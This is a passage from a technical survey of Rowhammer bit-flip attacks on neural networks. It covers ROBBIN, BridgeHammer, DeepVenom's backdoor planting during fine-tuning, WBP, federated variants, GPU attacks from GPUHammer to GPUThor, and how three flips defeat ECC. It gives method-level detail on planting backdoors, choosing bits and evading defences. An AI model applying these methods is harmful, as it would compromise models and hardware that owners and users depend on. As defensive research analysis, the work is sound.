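The physical evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues mapped 22,918 weak cells on two desktop machines, one with DDR3 and one with DDR4, and say they reproduced known techniques for flipping a chosen bit. But their released code flips the bit in software, and they report no separate results for models that also had unwanted flips.

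*ROBBIN* reports such results from three physically hammered DDR4 modules. It tested the attacks from *Don't Knock!* and OneFlip on each module, using the same maps of weak cells and the same trigger size and position. OneFlip reduced the accuracy of VGG-16, a larger classifier, on ordinary inputs from 93.3 per cent to 75.2, 52.5 and 66.7 per cent on the three modules, so the backdoor was no longer stealthy. The integer attack from *Don't Knock!* kept VGG-16's accuracy at about 92 per cent, but its success rate was only 63 per cent.

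ROBBIN's own attack accounts for the unwanted flips. For each promising page of weights, it takes the 20 most suitable physical pages and calculates how the model would behave with all of each one's flips. It keeps the page that most increases the success rate without pushing accuracy below a set limit. It reached success rates of about 90 per cent on all three modules, with accuracy above 83 per cent. ResNet-20 with integer weights needed 70 to 86 flips on 13 to 16 pages, which is fewer flips than the attack of Tol and colleagues caused in the same tests, counting the unwanted ones.

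Part of that success, however, came from the trigger alone. When the researchers kept the ResNet-20 weights off every vulnerable page, the trigger still worked on the integer model 62 per cent of the time and on the floating-point model 49 per cent. The flips therefore added about 33 and 41 percentage points, respectively.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) applied the same design to a desktop chip whose processor and built-in GPU share DDR4 memory. The attacker hammers from the processor, and the GPU then runs the damaged model. The attack flipped bits in real memory and averaged 88.9 per cent success and 86.3 per cent accuracy across three networks in two number formats. But the attacker must pause the victim's program twice, once to move the weights and once to hammer them. An ordinary user on a shared machine normally cannot pause another user's program.

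### Rowhammer through federated learning

All of these attackers run a program on the victim's machine. In *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2025) ask whether an attacker could disturb a model during training without running a program there. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train on their own data and send weight updates to a central server. To save bandwidth, each client may send only the largest 0.1 per cent of its changes, or fewer. If an attacker could make clients keep updating the same few weights, the server would keep accessing the same memory rows and might flip bits in the rows next to them.

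The attacker does this by adding faint noise to the sounds or images that the clients record. In simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained a program to choose the noise by trial and error, rewarding it when the clients' updates stayed in the same part of the model. They used three speech models and one image model, with 20 to 50 clients. Their main measure, the repeated update rate, is the share of updated weights that the next round updates again, and it ranged from 53.7 to 76.0 per cent. The results table has no figures for undisturbed clients, so it does not show how much of the repetition the attack caused.

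The researchers did produce bit flips, but in a separate experiment without any federated learning. They connected a DDR4 module to a programmable chip that sent it memory commands directly, and they measured how many activations of a row caused flips nearby. The average for the simpler of two hammering methods was about 240,000 within one 64-millisecond refresh period. They then estimated the activations on a server as

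A = R × (B × T / s),

where R is the repeated update rate, B the memory's peak bandwidth, T the refresh period and s the size of one update. The estimate exceeded 240,000 in four of eight combinations of model and update size. Yuan and colleagues never hammered a server through its clients, although the abstract speaks of "effectively inducing bit flips on server DRAM".

The term in brackets is the number of updates the server could process if it used all of the memory's bandwidth for them, which they acknowledge is an upper limit. For the image model with 0.1 per cent updates, it comes to 444,000 updates in 64 milliseconds. With 50 clients, each would have to train on fresh data and send a new update about every seven microseconds, far faster than phones and smart speakers can. The formula also assumes that every repeated update activates the targeted row again, which caching or batching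 on the server could prevent.

Yuan and colleagues concede that even if flips did occur, the attacker could not choose which rows they hit. The method might disrupt training, but an attacker could not use it to plant a chosen behaviour in the model.

### Applying the results to a model in training

The limits on position and direction still apply during training, but the attacker also has to predict the bit's value because the weights are changing. A cell that can only flip from 0 to 1 has no effect if training has already set the bit to 1. Exponent bits are fairly predictable late in training. A weight of 0.01 keeps the same exponent as long as it stays between about 0.0078 and 0.0156, while its last mantissa bits may change at every step.

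An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly an attacker's knowledge of a model goes out of date. They trained their models for up to five more epochs at a low learning rate, then attacked them using weights and triggers chosen from the old versions, trying several exponent bits in each weight. The best combinations still succeeded at least about 99 per cent of the time, but the average over all combinations was only 13 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 5 per cent or less on the other datasets. An attacker would have to find the good combinations by trying them on the running model, which is rarely possible during training.

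Placing the weights on the right pages also works differently during training. Tol and colleagues rely on the operating system keeping a copy of the weight file in memory and reusing it. A training program keeps its changing weights in its own working memory, so the attacker would have to influence which pages the program receives when it requests that memory. Timing may also be a problem, because each access to a memory row recharges its cells, and a program that updates the row very often leaves less time for a flip to develop.

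Further updates may correct some unwanted flips but may also weaken the planted behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a flip near the end of training would be saved with the model, but they did not test this.

The attacks on finished models all used desktop machines, whereas servers often have ECC memory. Most large models also train on GPUs with their own memory, so hammering the computer's main memory cannot change weights already copied to the GPU.

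## DeepVenom: a backdoor planted during fine-tuning by real bit flips

DeepVenom plants a backdoor by flipping bits in a model's weights while the owner is fine-tuning it. Cai and colleagues, who published it in 2024, describe it as the first end-to-end attack of this kind, covering everything from choosing the bits to flipping them in real memory while the training program runs. In 2022, Cai and colleagues had simulated bit flips in activations rather than weights.

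### What the attacker needs

The attack depends on these conditions:

- The victim starts from a public pre-trained model, and the attacker knows which one. The victim replaces its last layer with a new one that holds random values, then fine-tunes all the layers.
- The fine-tuning runs on the computer's main processor (CPU), so the weights are in main memory.
- The attacker has co-residence, in the form of an ordinary program without administrator rights.
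- The machine has DDR3 or DDR4 memory with enough weak cells.
- The attacker knows the victim's task and has about 5 per cent of the victim's training data.

The attacker does not need to know the victim's learning rate, optimizer or training time.

Many people fine-tune public models, so the first condition is easy to meet. The others are harder. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 labeled images, and an organization that trains on private data may never have published any of it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs do most machine-learning work, but argue that fine-tuning is light enough to do on CPUs as well. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy wrote alongside it that co-residence, partial data and knowledge of the victim's progress could be hard to obtain in practice, and that the evaluation covered only fine-tuning on CPUs.

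### Rehearsing on local copies

In DeepVenom, the attacker cannot read the victim's weights during fine-tuning, so they download the same pre-trained model, fine-tune several copies and look for bit flips that create a backdoor in those copies. If the victim's model develops in a similar way, the same flips should work there too. Researchers already knew that adversarial images often fool models other than the one they were made for, but Cai and colleagues found no earlier study of whether changes to weights transfer between models.

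Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so models with the same starting point stay similar except in the last layer, which the victim fills with random values that the attacker never sees. Older attacks such as TBT fail because they rely on that layer. Cai and colleagues tested TBT and ProFlip, another attack on finished models, by choosing flips on a local copy and applying them at the end of the victim's fine-tuning. Both attacks succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time on the local copy. On the victim's vision transformer (ViT), an image model, TBT succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time and ProFlip 1.4 per cent. On a ResNet-18, the rates were 48.3 per cent for TBT and 57.6 per cent for ProFlip, but their triggers succeeded 51.1 and 44.6 per cent of the time there without any flips.

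DeepVenom therefore works on the second-to-last layer. The attacker compares how strongly each neuron in that layer responds to images of the target class and to other images, and keeps the 20 to 100 neurons with the largest difference, which Cai and colleagues call signature neurons. Any last layer that has learned to recognize the target class will probably respond to them, whatever its exact weights. So if an image with the trigger activates the signature neurons, the victim's model should assign it to the target class.

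The trigger is a patch in the corner of the image, much smaller for the ViT (0.5 per cent of the picture) than for the other networks. The attacker adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until the signature neurons respond as strongly as possible, then looks for bit flips that strengthen the response further. The search tries to reduce

A(x + Δx) + λ · loss(f(x), y),

averaged over the local copies. Here x is an ordinary image, Δx the trigger, f(x) the model's prediction and y the correct label. A measures how far the signature neurons are from the desired level. The second term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets its importance.

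VGG16, the largest network in the DeepVenom experiments, has 138 million weights, so the attacker cannot try every flip and instead uses the gradient to estimate each flip's effect. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, and g is the gradient for that weight, the quantity above changes by roughly Δw · g. For example, if the gradient is −0.1, a flip that raises a weight from 0.02 to 0.32 should lower the quantity by about 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and 0.3 is large for a weight. The attacker therefore uses it only to pick ten candidates in each layer, then tries each of them and keeps the one that helps most. The search is then repeated for the next flip.

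### Choosing bits that fine-tuning leaves alone

A flip can transfer only if the bit has the same value in the victim's model as in the local copies. TBT and ProFlip do not account for this, and only 51 to 60 per cent of their flips were possible on the victim's model, which is little better than chance.

Cai and colleagues compared the bits of two models before and after fine-tuning. About half of the mantissa bits had changed, so an attacker could not predict them. In the three lowest exponent bits, a 0 rarely became a 1, and flipping one of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by at most 16. The highest exponent bit was just as stable, but flipping it broke training, so DeepVenom searches only the three lowest exponent bits.

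DeepVenom also uses five local copies, each with its own random last layer, and accepts a flip only if it is possible in all five. Cai and colleagues report that this raised the success rate on victims' models by an average of 12 per cent over a single copy, though they omit the detailed results. With five copies, nearly all the chosen flips were possible on the victims' models.

### Repeating the disturbance as the backdoor fades

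Fine-tuning on clean data gradually weakens a planted backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something else. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues made only the first group of flips and let fine-tuning continue. The attack worked well at first, but by the end of training its success rate had fallen to 51.5 per cent on VGG16 and 36.5 per cent on ResNet-50.

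DeepVenom deals with this by attacking repeatedly. During the rehearsal, the attacker tests the backdoor every 100 training steps. If it works on fewer than 97 per cent of triggered images, the attacker updates the trigger and searches for more flips. The rehearsal produces a schedule of flips to apply to the victim's model and a final trigger to use after deployment.

The first round needed the most flips, and most later rounds needed one or two. For VGG16, the schedule had 12 flips in the first round and seven across six later rounds. The ViT was harder to attack. Its first round reached the limit of 20 flips with a local success rate of only about 70 per cent, and the second round added 18 more.

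The intervals between rounds tended to grow as the backdoor stabilized. Cai and colleagues suggest that later flips correct the effect of the first group. Training may also remove the changes that conflict with the clean data and leave the others, so that each round builds on the changes that remain.

To test whether the backdoor would last, they trained two attacked models for 50 per cent longer. The success rate fell by no more than 1.3 per cent. This is a fairly gentle test, because the extra training used the same low learning rate. Later training on a new task might weaken the backdoor more. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether backdoors survive such updates, and introduces two designed to do so.

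### What the side channels supplied

DeepVenom gets its information about the running program from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine share. Most of this information is about memory layout, because the attacker has to know where each chosen bit lies within its memory page. That position is easy to calculate in a finished model loaded for use, where each layer's weights begin at the start of a page, but during training they may begin partway through one. The attacker learns from the cache where each layer begins and when the program is about to request memory for it, and can then influence which physical pages the weights will occupy. One placement was enough for the whole attack, because flips from different rounds never fell on the same page.

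The DeepVenom attacker also had to target the copy of the weights that persists from one training step to the next. The training program calculates its updates in temporary memory that it clears at every step, so flips there do not last.

The attacker could also tell from the cache when each training step began, and so follow the schedule from the rehearsal, but the timing mattered little. Cai and colleagues repeated the attack with different starting times and a fixed interval between rounds. On VGG16, the success rate varied by less than two percentage points across starting times in the first 90 per cent of fine-tuning. The rate fell to 84.7 per cent on one ResNet-18 when the attack began at the start of fine-tuning, and to between 87 and 88 per cent on two networks when it began at the end.

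The researchers ran the full attack on two desktop machines, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4, and report that more than 99 per cent of attempted flips succeeded. The paper does not give separate backdoor results for the two machines or say whether every test used physical flips. It also does not report how many unwanted flips occurred, although such flips were very damaging to OneFlip.

### Results on five models

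Cai and colleagues tested five combinations of network and dataset. The datasets included GTSRB (traffic signs), EuroSat (satellite images) and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). For each combination, they prepared one schedule and applied it to ten separate fine-tuning runs.

| Network and data | Flips | Rounds | Success with trigger alone (%) | Success with trigger and flips (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
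|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GTSRB | 19 | 7 | 18.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 12 | 46.6 | 97.8 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 11 | 3 | 53.5 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-50, EuroSat | 49 | 17 | 58.6 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 10 | 1.5 | 97.0 | 85.8 | 85.5 |

The attack's average success rate was 97.8 per cent. Accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack.

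The trigger alone had an average success rate of about 36 per cent, so the flips account for only part of the attack's success. On ResNet-50, the trigger worked more than half of the time without any hardware fault. The ViT provides the clearest evidence that the flips matter, because its trigger alone did barely better than the 1 per cent expected by chance, and 47 flips raised the success rate to 97 per cent.

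These baselines also make the experiment with a single round of flips harder to interpret. ResNet-50 reached 36.5 per cent in that experiment, below the 58.6 per cent that its trigger achieved without flips in the main test. The two tests probably used different triggers, since each round updates the trigger. If so, some of the benefit of repeating the attack comes from a better trigger rather than from the additional flips.

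### Where the attack fails

In the main tests, the victim used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00002. Cai and colleagues then applied the same schedules to victims with other settings, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer. The table lists the success rates in per cent.

| Network and data | Adam, 0.00001 | Adam, 0.00002 | Adam, 0.00005 | SGD, 0.0005 | SGD, 0.001 |
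|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GTSRB | 98.1 | 98.8 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 87.4 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 97.7 | 95.8 | 77.1 | 77.7 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50, EuroSat | 99.5 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 72.9 | 98.3 | 82.2 |

The worst result, 58.0 per cent for ResNet-18 on SVHN, is only slightly above the 53.5 per cent that the trigger achieved alone in the main test, so the flips had lost nearly all their effect. Cai and colleagues note that this schedule had only three rounds, which left a long time for the backdoor to fade. They also attribute the weak result partly to the mismatch between the attacker's settings and the victim's.

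But mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. The attacker's local copies used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00005. When the victim used the same settings, the average success rate was 85.5 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent when the victim used the lower rate of 0.00002. A higher learning rate probably hurts the attack even when the settings match, because the models move further from their common starting point and training overwrites the backdoor faster.

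The attack also needs enough of the victim's data. With 3 per cent of it, the success rate was still about 96 per cent on both ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and the ViT. With 2 per cent, it fell to 87.4 per cent on ResNet-18 and 65.0 per cent on the ViT, and with 1 per cent, to 47.8 and 40.2 per cent. The 47.8 per cent is about what the original trigger achieved on ResNet-18 without flips. For the ViT, 1 per cent of the data is only five images per class, too few to identify the signature neurons reliably. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the ten runs, so an attacker could not have predicted whether a particular attempt would work.

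### Limiting the range of the weights

Multiplying a weight by 16 often makes it larger than any other weight in its layer. Cai and colleagues tested a defence that exploits this. It records the largest and smallest weights in each layer of the pre-trained model, and during fine-tuning it resets any weight outside that range to the nearest limit.

| Network and data | Original attack, no defence | Original attack with defence | Adapted attack with defence |
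|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GTSRB | 98.8% with 19 flips | 17.7% with 19 flips | 91.3% with 52 flips |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.8% with 15 flips | 61.7% with 15 flips | 92.2% with 46 flips |

On VGG16 the defence removed the entire effect of the flips, since the trigger had succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time without them. On ResNet-18 it removed about 70 per cent of the effect.

An attacker who expects the defence can apply the same limits during the rehearsal and search for flips that still work. This adapted attack recovered most of the lost success but needed about three times as many flips. (For VGG16, the paper's text gives 91.8 per cent, while the table gives 91.3.) The extra flips make the physical attack harder because each needs a suitable weak cell.

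The defence adds little overhead and forces the attacker to do more work. But the paper does not report how it affects accuracy on ordinary images, which an owner would need to know before using it. Accuracy could suffer because useful fine-tuning may move some weights outside their original range.

### The GPU test

Cai and colleagues also applied the VGG16 and ResNet-18 schedules to models that they fine-tuned on an Nvidia A40 GPU. The success rates differed from the CPU results by less than 1.4 per cent. However, they changed the weights in software instead of physically flipping bits in the GPU's memory. The test therefore shows that the choice of bits does not depend on which processor does the training, but it does not show that an attacker could cause those flips on a GPU.

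The paper suggests that DeepVenom could also work where a GPU shares main memory with the CPU, but does not test this. Wang and colleagues later flipped bits in such shared memory with BridgeHammer, but only in models that had already been trained.

### An attack that does not need the victim's task

Later in 2024, *WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues) removed the need to know the victim's task or have any of its data. The attacker chooses the flips and the trigger using only the public model and 256 images from its original training data. The attacker searches for flips that make the model's internal representations of triggered and ordinary images as different as possible. Whatever last layer the victim adds will then probably misclassify the triggered images.

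DeepVenom makes the model choose a particular class, while WBP counts any wrong answer as a success. By that easier measure, WBP succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time across six networks with four tasks each, using 27 to 65 bit flips. After the researchers removed the least useful flips, 11 to 48 were enough for a 99.3 per cent success rate.

WBP also worked at higher learning rates. With SGD at 0.005, five times the rate at which DeepVenom's success rate dropped to 58.0 per cent on SVHN, WBP succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on all four networks tested. Pushing an image out of its correct class is presumably easier than pushing it into a chosen one. When the researchers made fine-tuning ten times longer on four networks, the average success rate fell by only 2.4 per cent, to 97.5.

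The paper proposes protecting the weights most useful to the attacker, either with strong error correction in software or by storing them in memory with hardware-guaranteed integrity. Protecting the top 1,000 weights cut the attack's success rate to 3.9 per cent on ResNet-18 and 1.8 per cent on DenseNet121. On VGG16 and EfficientNet it reduced the success rate by only about 30 per cent, so the attacker evidently had many other weights to choose from in those networks.

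Cai and colleagues also tried two backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse, which looks for triggers linked to a particular class, detected only 7.1 per cent of the WBP backdoors in models based on VGG16. K-Arm flagged three of four attacked models but did not correctly identify how the backdoor made them misclassify inputs. The researchers treat this as a partial failure, although an owner deciding whether to discard a model may need only the warning. They do not report how often K-Arm flags clean models, so it is hard to judge how reliable such a warning is.

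### An independent extension to federated learning

A French group (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to federated learning in *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*. They simulated an attacker who flips bits on one client's machine while several clients fine-tune a shared model. Their attack builds on WBP, so it causes misclassification without controlling which wrong class the model predicts.

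The server averages the clients' models, which dilutes each flip. Suppose that five clients take part in a round and a flip raises one client's copy of a weight from 0.06 to 0.96. If the other four copies stay near 0.06, the new shared value is

(4 × 0.06 + 0.96) / 5 = 0.24.

The attacker has to flip more bits in the same weight in later rounds to bring the shared value close to 0.96. For ResNet-18, this raised the number of flips from 36 to 165, spread over 19 rounds in which the attacked client took part. The attack reached a success rate of 94 per cent, and the backdoor stayed strong for more than 1,000 rounds. On a ViT, the backdoor began to fade after about 300 rounds for two of the three tasks.

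Work by Vuillod and colleagues supports the suspicion that low learning rates help these attacks. They observe that DeepVenom relies on certain bits staying stable and describe its learning rates as particularly low. In their simulations, which used SGD, the attack worked well at a learning rate of 0.001 but usually failed at 0.01, where it also disturbed ordinary training noticeably. They advise owners to choose the highest learning rate that still suits the task.

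They also tested norm clipping, in which the server limits the overall size of the weights it accepts from each client. A tight limit stopped the original attack. An adapted version could get past most limits, but it needed about four times as many flips, including several in the same weight within one round. Vuillod and colleagues consider that unrealistic with Rowhammer, which can flip only one chosen bit per memory page.

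### Replications, language models and adapters

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication or a rebuttal of DeepVenom's physical attack. The evidence for real bit flips during fine-tuning therefore comes from a single research group.

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues compare DeepBaR with DeepVenom without replicating DeepVenom. The 97.4 per cent they quote for DeepVenom matches its VGG16 result on the attacker's local copies. Its VGG16 result on the victims' models was 98.8 per cent, slightly above DeepBaR's best result.

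There also appears to be no published attack that flips bits during language model fine-tuning. Vuillod and colleagues list language models as future work. Existing bit-flip attacks on language models target finished models. For example, *BitHydra* (2025) describes bit-flip attacks as changes to a deployed model's parameters. *TFL* (2026) selects up to 50 flips in a language model's last layer and describes a Rowhammer procedure for making them.

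Many people fine-tune language models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an adapter by poisoning its training data, but does not use hardware faults.

DeepVenom's method would not work directly on adapters. It depends on knowing the victim's starting weights, but a new adapter normally starts with random values and zeros. The model's original weights are public and do not change during training, so their bits would be easy to predict. But the victim usually saves only the adapter, so a flip in the original weights would disappear when someone loaded the adapter onto a clean copy of the model. Its effect could survive only if the flip had influenced what the adapter learned, or if the victim merged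 the adapter with the altered weights and saved the result.

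## Rowhammer on GPUs, from GPUHammer to GPUThor

Most training keeps the weights in the GPU's own memory, where Cai and colleagues had tested DeepVenom only in software. The first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card appeared in July 2025, and four more followed by August 2026. The attacks went from causing eight bit flips on one card to as many as 377,000 per gigabyte, and the last one got past the error correction Nvidia had recommended as protection.

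All of these flips were in GDDR6, a type of DRAM whose chips sit on the board around the GPU. Consumer cards, workstation cards and some server cards use GDDR. The accelerators that do most large-scale training, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the chips in layers. No one has published a Rowhammer flip on a GPU with HBM.

### Eight flips on one card

A GPU's memory is harder to hammer than main memory. Each access takes about four times as long, and the chips refresh their cells more often, so an attacker can activate a row fewer times between refreshes. GDDR6 chips also have a defence called target row refresh, which is common in DDR4 memory too. The chip keeps a short list of the rows that programs activate most often and refreshes their neighbours early. Because the list is short, an attacker can fill it with decoy rows far from the target.

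In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame both obstacles with an ordinary program on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. They hammered four memory banks, about 1 per cent of the card's memory, for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. The same method produced none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

They then used single bit flips to damage image classifiers that were making predictions on the A6000. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card, as customers of some cloud services do. The victim's software reused freed memory immediately, which let the attacker place the model's weights on a weak cell.

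The weights were 16-bit numbers with five exponent bits. Turning the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies such a weight by 2^16, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips tested hit that bit, and either one could cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent or less. The other two hit the mantissa and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with the weights in a different place in memory, but on average eight attempts were enough.

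Such a flip would probably ruin a training run, because in bfloat16 the same position also holds the top exponent bit, where a flip does even more damage. But GPUHammer's flips were too few and too drastic to plant a backdoor as DeepVenom did.

### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

Three more attacks appeared in April 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues worked out which rows are physical neighbours, so they could hammer a target row from both sides. They tested 17 RTX A6000 cards and found bit flips on 16. In six hours they got between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte of hammered memory, averaging 1,032. GPUHammer's method averaged 44 on the same 16 cards.

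The other two attacks, *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), produced fewer flips and matter mainly because they used them to take over the computer. Press coverage sometimes confuses the April attacks. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000, then mentions a test of 25 GDDR6 cards that appears to be the GDDRHammer survey. Eight of those 25 were newer cards on which Hu and colleagues found no flips.

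Earlier attacks activated the decoys about as often as the rows next to the target, which wasted much of the effort. Hammering the adjacent rows harder had brought little benefit because GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the count again by avoiding this merging. It found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off, extrapolating from four banks on each card.

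The RTX A5000 had the highest rate, about 1.4 flips per 4 kilobytes, and the A6000 had about 0.4. The A5000's rate is roughly an eighth of that in the DDR3 memory on which Tol and colleagues planted a backdoor in a trained model. Judging by density alone, an attacker might now be able to flip some targeted bits in a model's weights on these cards, but no one has published an attempt.

Decoys would not work against every refresh-based defence. With refresh management, the memory controller counts the activations in each bank and, when there are too many, pauses to let the chip refresh threatened rows. Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for each row, so decoys cannot push a row off a list. The GDDR6 standard includes refresh management, but hardware makers do not always use it, and Hu and colleagues cite work showing that processors with DDR5 memory do not. Lin and colleagues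 suggest in the GPUThor paper that some chips with GDDR6X, a faster variant, do use it, which may help explain why they found no flips in GDDR6X memory.

### How error correction works, and how three flips defeat it

Workstation cards can protect their memory with the usual form of ECC, a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting code. A small version protects four data bits with four check bits. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 take whatever values give each of these groups an even number of 1s:

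- Check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. The data 1011 become 0110011, followed by an eighth bit of 0. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, and the numbers of the failing checks add up to the flipped bit's position. If two bits flip, some checks fail but the total stays even.

| Positions that flip | Failing checks | Total number of 1s | What the memory does | Data the program gets |
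|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back | 1011 (correct) |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | None |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 2 | Odd | Flips position 2 | 0000 (wrong) |

In the last row, the three flips produce the same pattern as a single flip in position 2, so the memory changes that bit even though it was correct. The hardware records this as an ordinary repair. Every later check passes because all eight bits are now 0, which is the valid code for the data 0000.

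Nvidia does not disclose its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that it uses eight check bits for every 128 bits of data. Such a code needs nine check bits to detect every double flip in a block of that size, so either the real layout is different or some double flips also go undetected.

With ECC off, the four GPUThor cards had 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three flips. The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't allow it. With ECC on, hammering four of the A6000's banks caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error, in which the card turned three flips into four.

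Stronger codes exist for main memory, including some that can repair the failure of an entire chip. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a paper on Nvidia's research site about memory errors caused by radiation, calls this approach expensive and impractical on GPUs because GPUs fetch each piece of data from a single chip.

### What an operator would notice

With ECC off, the hardware doesn't report bit flips, so the owner can notice them only through their effects on the program. The attack is conspicuous when ECC is on. On the A6000, every uncorrectable error stopped all the programs on the card and made a reset necessary. This happened about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that it would happen every 20 minutes on the A5000. If a cloud machine takes about 18 minutes to recover, hourly crashes would keep it down for about five and a half hours a day.

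After such an error, the card also replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. The ninth error in one bank sets a failure flag that makes the card eligible for return to Nvidia, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. To continue the experiment, the researchers used their rights as the card's owners to stop it from replacing rows.

Single flips that the card repairs also leave a trace by raising a counter that any user can read, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The silent error looked like an ordinary repair and did not cause the card to retire a row.

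An attacker who hammered blindly would therefore cause dozens of crashes for each silent error, and a training run that crashed every hour would soon attract attention. A more patient attacker can look for weak cells one at a time and avoid triggering two together. This search took about four days on the A6000, and the attack then took under two minutes. Without ECC, GPUThor needed about a minute in total. The researchers conclude that ECC is insufficient, which is true against a determined attacker, but ECC still made the attack several thousand times slower.

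The A100 and later data-centre cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encounters it. That limits the damage from crashes but does nothing about silent errors.

### Cards with and without flips

| Attack | Card | Memory | ECC | Flips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 8 in four banks (16 per GB) | Model accuracy cut from 80% to 0.1% |
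| GPUHammer | RTX 3080 laptop | GDDR6 | Off | 0 | None |
| GPUHammer | A100 | HBM2e | Built into the chips | 0 | None |
| GDDRHammer | 17 RTX A6000s | GDDR6 | Off | 233–4,051 per GB on 16 cards, 0 on one | Access to all main memory |
| GDDRHammer | 8 RTX 6000 Adas | GDDR6X | Off | 0 | None |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 1,171 and 202 (press figures) | Access to all main memory |
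| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 45 per GB | Administrator rights on the computer |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | Off | 72,768 per GB | Takeover in about a minute |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | Off | 75,024 per GB | Takeover in about a minute |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | Off | 377,552 per GB | Takeover in under a minute |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 114,488 per GB | Takeover in about a minute |
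| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | On | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent error in four banks | Crashes; administrator rights |
| GPUThor | RTX 3080 laptop, A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | Not reported | 0 | None |
| GPUThor | RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | Not reported | 0 | None |
| GPUThor | A30 | HBM2 | Not reported | 0 | None |

Hu and colleagues list the Ada workstation cards as having GDDR6X memory, while the GPUThor paper treats them as newer GDDR6 cards.

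GPUHammer's failure to find bit flips on the A100 is weak evidence that the A100 is safe. Its method found only eight flips in four banks of an A6000, while GPUThor's found about 57,000 in the same number of banks on that model. GPUThor's stronger method found no flips on the A30, which is better evidence, but the researchers had developed that method on GDDR6 and tried it on only one gigabyte of the card's memory.

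HBM is vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. Lin and colleagues note in the GPUHammer paper that when laboratory tests bypassed the GPU and sent commands directly to HBM2 chips, bits flipped after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 12,000 on the A6000. HBM2e and HBM3 chips contain their own ECC, which repairs single flips inside the chip, making an attack harder and hiding weak cells from researchers. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a Rowhammer test of a GPU with HBM3 or later memory, such as the H100 and its successors.

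Nvidia considers the risk broader than the experiments have shown. According to the GPUBreach paper, the company's security notice indicates that the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected, and the last two include its main HBM accelerators. The notice, issued in July 2025, recommended turning on ECC, and Nvidia gave Hu and colleagues the same advice when they reported GDDRHammer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that this advice was correct for the attacks known at the time. That advice remained correct for about a year, which is a reason to date any claim that an attack is infeasible. CyberInsider reports that Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026.

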